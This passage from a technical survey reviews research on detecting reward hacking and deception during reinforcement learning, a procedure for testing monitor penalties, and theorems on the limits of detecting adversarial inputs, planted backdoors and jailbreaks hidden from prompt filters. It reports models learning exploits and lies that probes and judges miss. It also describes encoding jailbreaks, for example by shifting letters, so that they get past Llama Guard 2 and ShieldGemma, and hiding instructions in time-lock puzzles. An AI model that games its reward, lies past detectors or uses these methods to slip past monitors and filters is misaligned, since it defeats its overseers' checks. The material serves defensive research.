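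This suggests some reason for optimism about detection, because a model that still uses an exploit has to represent the information the exploit requires, and a new detector can look for it. But the new representation may be harder to find. The researchers showed this in a second small network, which included nonlinear layers, by repeatedly updating the blocked direction during training. When they updated it every 20 steps or more, a new linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the feature's variance. When they updated it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the feature with almost no loss of accuracy. These figures come from a single run of a toy network, so they are a reason to try nonlinear probes, but they can't be used to estimate how often large models need them.

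### Errors the model can learn

The inequality for the penalty assumes the detector's errors are random. A real detector repeats the same mistakes, so training can find the exploits it misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested how much this matters.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. They did ten runs in each setting and counted a run as reward hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the model had lost most of its ability to solve the problems. With a penalty from either an activation probe or a language-model judge, most runs still met this definition.

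For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that knew the true labels but gave wrong answers at random, with an accuracy of 90% or 70%. These did at least as well as probes and judges whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The optimizer could not evade the simulated monitors because their errors followed no pattern. Developers cannot build such a monitor, since it needs the true labels, but the comparison shows that accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a penalty will work.

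The inequality helps to interpret the result. For a monitor of accuracy a that is equally accurate on exploits and honest work, t is a and f is 1 − a. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, so λ is 1 and honest work pays if

p > 2(1 − a).

At 90% monitor accuracy, honest work earns more reward than hacking if the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that it was solving about 35% when hacking usually began to spread, so honest work earned more. At 70% accuracy the model would need to solve more than 60%, so hacking still earned more. This monitor at least matched the real ones, probably because the real monitors' accuracy fell so far during training.

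A probe can lose accuracy because the model's text has moved into one of the probe's existing blind spots or because the model's activations have shifted. To tell these apart, the researchers ran the trained model's answers through the original model and compared the probe's scores on both models' activations. A low score in the original model means the text is in a blind spot, and a lower score in the trained model for the same text means the activations have shifted. In these runs, the model first learned exploits that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common.

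These shifts occurred even though the penalty reached the model only through the reward. This seems to conflict with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results, in which the detectors kept working. Perhaps their penalties stopped hacking early, so the model was rarely rewarded for undetected exploits. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues also saw shifts with a more specialized probe that suppressed hacking. They trained that probe on exploits from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, hacking never took hold and the activations did not shift. With new seeds, the probe's scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

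Held-out detectors can miss the same cases as the penalized detector. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in the penalty fell by 43%, and that of three other language-model judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges relied on the same kind of evidence, which may be why they all became less accurate. The held-out detector that worked for Jiang and colleagues used activations, while the penalized one used word counts. A useful held-out detector should therefore use different evidence from the penalized one, not just come from a different company.

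Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all performed similarly beforehand. Letting judges reason before answering improved one and made another worse.

Small or infrequent penalties had no effect on hacking, and there was generally less hacking in settings where the monitor had more influence on the reward. But when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, the model degenerated in 40% of runs and gave almost only incorrect answers, though these runs would have looked successful if judged only by the number of exploits.

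Making honest success easier also helped. When the researchers replaced hard problems with easier ones, the model's starting success rate rose from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, hacking then took hold in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and about 70 steps later. Doubling the training time for the easy problems changed the results only slightly. Easier problems probably helped because honest answers earned reward often enough to compete with the exploit before the model had learned it well.

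Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In medical conversations, the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They combined lower alarm thresholds and easier questions with either a stronger judge or a different use of the probe, which reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task, the exploit was to invent facts. A better judge reduced this by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of examples in its training data, but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during reinforcement learning.

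### Room to explore

A model can find a detector's blind spots more easily if it can try many answers of its own. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a lie detector that influenced the labels rather than the reward directly. They wrote 65,000 questions about information given in the prompt, each with a true and a false answer. A small probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B flagged likely lies. The simulated labelling gave a true answer 1 point, a lie the probe caught −1, and a lie it missed 2.

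If the model lied without regard to the detector, each lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. Lying would beat telling the truth only when the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. In practice, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70% to 75%. The difference suggests that the models had found lies that the detector missed. The researchers confirmed that these models nearly always evaded it.

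By contrast, models trained on the same labels with direct preference optimization (DPO) lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. They learned that labellers often preferred lies, but because DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers instead of letting the model write new ones, they had little opportunity to learn which lies would go unnoticed.

Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong KL penalty reduced lying towards zero during reinforcement learning, while with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, the KL penalty made much less difference. The starting model had already been trained to be honest, so the penalty might help less with a less honest one.

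One model, trained against a detector with a 57% true positive rate, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above true answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. An adaptive form of best-of-N produces similar clustering below the threshold.

### Filtering instead of penalizing

A developer can also remove flagged answers from the training data instead of penalizing them. Wang and colleagues tested this with the detector Gradient Fingerprint. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploits dominated and sampled answers from that model. They kept the answers with correct results, removed those that the detector flagged as exploits, and trained the model further on what remained.

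The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved. In mathematics and code, an answer counted only if it passed the counterfactual test with a wrong hint.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Further training on random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
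| Further training on answers filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Further training on answers filtered by Gradient Fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

Gradient Fingerprint did best among the filters on all three tasks, though it recovered only part of the performance lost to the loophole. In mathematics, 88% of the answers it kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. On code, random selection and TRACE left the model worse than it started, so removing too few exploits can reinforce them. The filter ran only once, so the model had little chance to adapt to it. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering would be a harder test, because any exploits that passed the filter would become more common with each round.

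Filtering during reinforcement learning gave mixed results. Wong and colleagues found that dropping flagged answers prevented the shift in activations that penalties had caused, but the model still learned exploits that the probe missed. When Fel and colleagues removed every attempt that opened the forbidden file in the number puzzle, the behaviour stopped in only one of three runs. Removing an attempt withholds its reward but doesn't directly discourage the model from repeating the behaviour. A penalty does, but it also creates a stronger incentive to evade the detector.

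### A procedure for testing a penalty

The following procedure combines the checks that distinguished real success from evasion in these experiments.

1. Define the exploit and choose a way to measure it that does not use the detector. Suitable measures include a swapped hint, a repaired grader or a log of the files that the model opened. Measure the exploit rate and the honest success rate p before training.

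2. Choose one detector for the penalty and hold out at least two that use different evidence, such as one that reads the finished answer and one that reads activations. Do not use the held-out detectors to set the penalty, stop training or choose among runs. Keeping the run with the fewest held-out alarms out of twenty is a best-of-20 search against that detector.

3. Estimate t and f on the model's own answers and check that λ(t − f) exceeds 1 − p by a wide margin. If λ would have to be very large, first lower the false positive rate or add easier problems. Pass the penalty through the reward, without gradients through the detector, unless the purpose is to study those gradients.

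4. Train with several random seeds. Include runs with no penalty and runs with a meaningless score of the same size, such as a random direction in the activations. If the meaningless penalty also stops the exploit, the detector was not responsible.

5. At fixed intervals, draw a random sample of answers regardless of whether any detector flagged them. Apply the counterfactual test, count the honest successes, and calculate the true and false positive rates of every detector on this sample. Label failed attempts at the exploit as well as successful ones.

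6. If the penalized detector has lost accuracy, find out how. Run known exploits through the new model to test for a shift in activations, and run new exploits through the original model to test for a change in the text. Then try a new alarm level, a newly fitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, another layer and finally a separate model. Fit and test the new detectors on different problems.

7. Accept that the exploit has stopped only if the counterfactual tests find few exploits and honest success has not fallen. The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. Finding no exploits in 300 randomly chosen answers shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

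8. Continue training for at least twice as long as planned and repeat the measurements. If the exploit returns while the penalized detector remains silent, replace the detector and start again from a checkpoint before the penalty, because a model that has already learned to avoid one detector may also avoid the next.

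## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Theorems establish whether a developer could build a detector that attackers cannot beat, but only for a few precisely defined situations. As explained earlier, no test can detect a message hidden with a perfect scheme. Other theorems concern altered images, changes planted in a model, and prompts that conceal an instruction. Each theorem depends on what the attacker can change, what the defender can see and how much computing each side can do, so it may not apply to a case that looks similar.

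### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works for changes to an image up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that finds the true label for changes up to half that size, given unlimited computing time. The detector's option to refuse an answer, which seems to make its task easier, therefore at most doubles the size of the change that can be handled.

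Suppose a detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on a photograph x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The following procedure turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects.

1. Run the detector on the incoming picture x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that picture.
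3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by changing x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find a picture that the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different picture x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x and its label is correct too. The classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every photograph where the detector is robust at distance ε.

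Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because neither turns one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit by choosing the nearer codeword.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any picture within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If this detector accepted an altered picture with the wrong label, every picture within ε/2 would have the same wrong label, including one halfway back to the original, which the classifier should label correctly. The detector loses some accuracy because it also rejects ordinary pictures on which the classifier is not robust.

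### Using the proof to check published claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with the much better tested results on robust classifiers. A detector that is robust on at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of altered pictures missed + error rate on ordinary pictures)

of photographs at distance ε implies a classifier with at least that accuracy at ε/2. For example, one detector for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 5%, missed at most 19% of altered pictures and falsely flagged at most 20% of ordinary ones, for changes with an L2 distance of up to 4. These figures imply a classifier that is right at least 56% of the time at a distance of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of managed 10%.

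He did the same for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any that existed. Several used fingerprints described in the section on images.

| Detector | Pictures | Largest change | Implied accuracy at half that change | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
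| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Comparison with a smoothed image | ImageNet | L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Noise and gradient-step tests | ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel value | At least 7% | 5% |
| Change in scores under noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

The last detector in the table is one of the two exceptions. None of the other 12 papers mentioned a breakthrough in classification, and the most likely explanation is that the attacks they tested were too weak. Most had tested only attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the 12 detectors.

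The check also works on newer detectors. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained against attacks on itself missed 57% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, with a false positive rate of about 5%. At most, these rates guarantee a classifier with 38% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifiers had already reached about 79% at that size by 2022, so the claim is believable. A paper that reports only an AUROC can't be checked this way, because the formula needs a true and a false positive rate at the same alarm level.

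Defences with mathematical guarantees provide some evidence that the factor of two is realistic. In Tramèr's comparison, the best such classifier was guaranteed to classify 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a distance of 4/255, and the best such detector was guaranteed to handle 37% correctly at 8/255. At twice these distances, the figures were 33% for classifiers and 32% for detectors.

### What the proof leaves open

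The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run in a reasonable time. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can move up or down by as many as four brightness levels, there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, pictures to search. A gradient search might find a picture that the detector accepts much sooner, and any accepted picture gives the right label, but the search isn't guaranteed to find one. A robust detector could therefore exist even if no one can build an equally robust classifier that runs in a reasonable time.

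Tramèr doubts that this rescues the 12 claims. The procedure needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and lack of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on altered pictures can already resist every attack on their training pictures, but they fail on new ones. Nobody has yet found a way to fix that failure with unlimited computing at classification time. This argument rests on experience and is not part of the proof.

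The definition of robustness is also strict, because it counts a photograph as a failure if any picture within the limit fools the detector, even one that no attacker could find. A detector that relies on a secret, such as the nudges that Dathathri and colleagues used, may be useful without being robust in this sense. The same is true of tests on a batch of pictures or a sequence of queries, which may let a single altered picture through.

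The proof requires a correct label and a limit on the size of the change, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It applies to small changes to photographs. It doesn't apply to a sticker placed in a scene, because a sticker's size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which is not a distance of this kind. It also doesn't apply to a jailbreak of any length, an answer chosen from many drafts or a program written to game its tests, since none of these is a slightly altered copy of an item with a known label.

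### A game about planted changes

An attacker who supplies the model, rather than only searching for inputs to it, can plant a backdoor, a change that alters the model's answer on certain inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious trainer can do this without detection. In one construction, the model checks each input for a digital signature, and someone who can only query the model has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. In another, even a defender who can read the whole model cannot tell it from an honestly trained one.

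The defender may do better by testing when the suspicious input arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this case as a game in which every function outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class, such as decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
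2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a changed function f*, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share η of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as needed, and then has to say which pair it is.

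Guessing wins half the time.

The defender can win the game because the attacker must choose the original function f before seeing the random trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger, and a changed function that answers 1 at some other random place. Whether the defender received the original or the changed function, it would have a function with a 1 at a random place, together with a random input, and could only guess which function it was. In the actual game, the attacker has to make a change to f that works wherever the trigger falls.

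### How often the defender can win

With unlimited computing, the answer depends on the share η and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of functions on a line that answer 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it has VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either answer, but the lower of two points can never get 1 while the higher gets 0.

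Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defence's probability of failure grows in proportion to dη until the defence does no better than guessing. A defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dη, and for some distributions no defender can win with probability above 1 − (d − 1)η/2. For those distributions, if d = 1,000 and the change affects one input in a million (η = 10⁻⁶), the best defence wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the change may affect one input in a thousand (η = 10⁻³), the attacker can limit the defender to roughly a 50% chance of winning.

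The attacker's side of the proof uses d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a pattern at random and flips only the answer on the trigger. The result is another pattern from the same class, just as likely as the original, so the defender has no evidence of whether the answer was flipped.

To check a suspicious input, the defender runs the function on m − 1 random inputs and uses a learning algorithm to predict the function's output on the suspicious input from these examples alone. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

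Using more examples improves the predictions but also raises the chance of including an input that the attacker changed. The proof balances these by setting the number of examples, m, to about 1/(5η), which is 200,000 in the example above. Each set of examples then has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, so most of the votes come from clean sets. A prediction from a clean set is wrong at most d/m, or 0.5%, of the time. The method works because a function with such a small change is unusual in its class, and relearning it from examples usually removes the change.

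### When the defender has limited time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, the same voting method gives a fast defence. But some classes are easy to defend and hard to learn. In a large collection of random functions, for example, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't make a small change.

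A fast defence is impossible for general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. They assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, which here means scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was the original.

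In the proof, the attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. To make the changed function, the attacker removes from the key exactly the information needed to compute the answer on the trigger, and writes the opposite answer into the program. The scrambling hides the program's special treatment of that input, and the damaged key no longer reveals the original answer. Detection would be easy with the original key, but a defender who has only the scrambled program can read every line of it and still do only negligibly better than guessing in any practical amount of time.

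Defence is very fast for decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. A leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs, so the defender only has to count the bits the tree checked and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input for which the tree reads 17 or more different bits. Each leaf at this depth or deeper receives less than one input in 100,000, so the false positive rate is below 1%. A planted change affects at least every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the changed one. If the change affects fewer than one input in ten billion, at least one of those two leaves must be deep. For at least 99% of triggers, the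 leaf in the original tree is shallow, so the leaf in the changed tree must be deep and the defender rejects the trigger.

The test takes no longer than running the tree once, and it inspects how the function reached its answer and does not learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic and hope to find more. The test cannot be extended to formulas made of AND and OR gates simply by flagging inputs that send an unusual combination of signals to some gate. Christiano and colleagues give a formula with a planted change in which every gate receives only common combinations of signals, even on the trigger.

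### Planted changes and search against a fixed model

The game applies to a company that buys a model from an untrusted supplier and worries about a rare, planted failure. It assumes the company knows the class of possible models and the distribution of ordinary inputs, and that the failure works for a randomly drawn trigger.

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak or an altered image leaves the model unchanged and picks an input because the model already fails on it. The game rules out triggers chosen this way, so neither the guarantee nor the impossibility result settles how well such inputs can be detected. The voting defence would probably do badly against them, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, as shown by attacks that transfer from one model to another.

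The theorem also does not cover a model that has learned to exploit its grader. Such a model may cheat on half of its tasks, a far larger share than the theorem allows, and those tasks were not drawn at random.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of being in training. They point out that their analogy to it is flawed. The misbehaviour would come from the training process and would not have to work for a random trigger, and retraining the model by a similar process might reproduce it. They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled program, although trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. Even if it did, they think a developer who has the whole training history may know enough to detect the trigger.

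### Detecting an attack and answering it safely

A defender who can answer an adversarial input correctly may not need to detect it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares defence by detection with defence by mitigation. In both, an honest trainer publishes a model, and an attacker studies it and sends back one or more inputs. Nearly all the answers to these inputs must be valid unless the defender raises an alarm, and ordinary inputs should rarely set off the alarm. Under detection, the answers are those of the published model, while under mitigation the defender may compute new ones.

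For classification, detecting attacks and mitigating them are equivalent. A defender who can detect attacks can use the published model's answers and raise the same alarms, which already counts as mitigation. A defender who can mitigate attacks can compute the safe answer and raise an alarm if it differs from the published model's answer. Each input has only one correct label, so a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. Turning mitigation into detection loosens the guarantees, with the tolerated error rate growing about sevenfold and the chance of a false alarm about eightfold.

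Unlike Tramèr's procedure, both conversions are fast and set no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. But they prove something weaker, because both defenders may refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every picture.

The comparison stops working when an input has many valid answers. Two good replies to the same question will usually differ, so a detector that flagged every disagreement would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, which proves that the difficulty can be fundamental.

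Every input in this task has a difficulty level and comes with a cryptographic proof of that level. A valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level at least k + √k. A model trained on K samples can give valid answers only up to a level of about K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. If K is a million, the attacker needs about 2,000 rounds to reach an input that the model cannot answer validly.

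The attacker then encrypts this input. Half of all ordinary inputs in the task are also encrypted, so a detector cannot tell the hard one from the rest, even with far more samples than the model had. The defender can still answer it, because this kind of encryption lets the defender compute a valid answer without decrypting the input. The attacker cannot get much beyond level K, so the defender needs only a number of fresh samples proportional to √K, about a thousand here.

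The current version of the paper has a new title and new names for the two kinds of defence. It keeps this result and adds a second task in which the scarce resource is computing time instead of samples. If training took S steps, the defender needs roughly √S more steps to answer the attacker's input, which it does by continuing a long calculation from the point the input has reached. No detection-based defence of comparable size exists for this task.

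The second task is also relevant to an older question, whether every task has either a defence or a transferable attack, meaning one that fools every defender with limited resources. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) had shown that every learning task has at least one of a transferable attack, a defence, or a way to watermark a model's output with a hidden signal. The second task has no transferable attack and no defence by detection, so some generative tasks have neither. The argument doesn't work for classification, because mitigation would give the defender a detector in that setting.

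The equivalence applies to image classifiers and other systems with a single correct answer, provided that the trainer is honest. The separation shows only that some generative task behaves this way. It doesn't show that jailbreaks are impossible to detect, or that anyone can answer them safely. It does give a reason to look for defences that don't depend on detection, such as paraphrasing every text to destroy hidden messages. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove planted changes from a model without detecting them, when the correct function is close to linear or to a simple polynomial. In the simplest case, the defender replaces f(x) with f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r. For a linear function the result is the same, but the model receives only random-looking inputs, which are unlikely to be triggers.

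### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Companies often screen prompts with a small model before passing them to a large one. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap in computing power can be enough to make the filter fail.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve. In the classic version from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Nobody knows how to speed this up by using more computers, but the puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

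An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose each word, so the attacker substitutes the puzzle for those bits and has the language model write an innocent-looking prompt. The large model that receives the prompt recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. If the large model can compute for 100 seconds and the filter screening its prompts can compute for one, the attacker can set a puzzle that takes 50 seconds to solve. The filter then cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one, however well it was trained. This method resembles the undetectable hidden messages described earlier, but the sender and receiver don't need a shared key. The receiver only needs more computing time than the filter.

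The theorem requires many different innocent prompts and a filter that runs much faster than the model. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also considers a model that cooperates with the attacker, either through a shared secret key or through a public key of its own. In that case every filter that runs in polynomial time fails, even if it is slower than the model.

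The large model in the proof is artificial because it contains a special routine for recovering the bits and solving puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that an external filter has to work for every model it might protect. That standard is reasonable for a regulator who cannot inspect the model, but for a developer who knows that its model has no such routine, the theorem is only a warning about what a large gap in computing power makes possible.

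A simple experiment suggests that part of this gap can already be exploited with present models. Ball and colleagues encoded 1,097 jailbreaks, for example by moving each letter three places along the alphabet, and added a request that the model decode the text before responding to it. Encoding raised the share of jailbreaks that got past Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, from 34% to 88%, and the share that got past the smaller ShieldGemma from 79% to 92%. These figures count only what passed the filter, and the paper gives only two examples of a leading model's response, both from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Encoded text also looks nothing like ordinary writing, so a perplexity filter would probably catch it. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of small filters, but it doesn't demonstrate the undetectability in the theorem.

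Filters that reword prompts have a similar limit. Researchers have proved that if a watermark survives a certain kind of editing, an attacker can build prompts that still trigger a suitable model after a filter edits them that way. No known watermark survives every edit that keeps the meaning, so the theorem doesn't rule out thorough paraphrasing as a defense.

A separate theorem covers filters on a model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones. The measure may take far longer to compute than either the model or the filter has time for, as with the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. The theorem is therefore about harm that nobody can recognize in time, and it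 does not rule out a filter that looks for bomb recipes or a grader that checks whether a program deleted its tests.

The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter works from outside the model. In the proof, the large model has to solve a puzzle to unlock the instruction before following it, and a monitor that reads activations might recognize the instruction at that point. A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals. Such access removes this obstacle, but the result on scrambled programs shows that a defender can read an entire model and still be unable to recognize a trigger.
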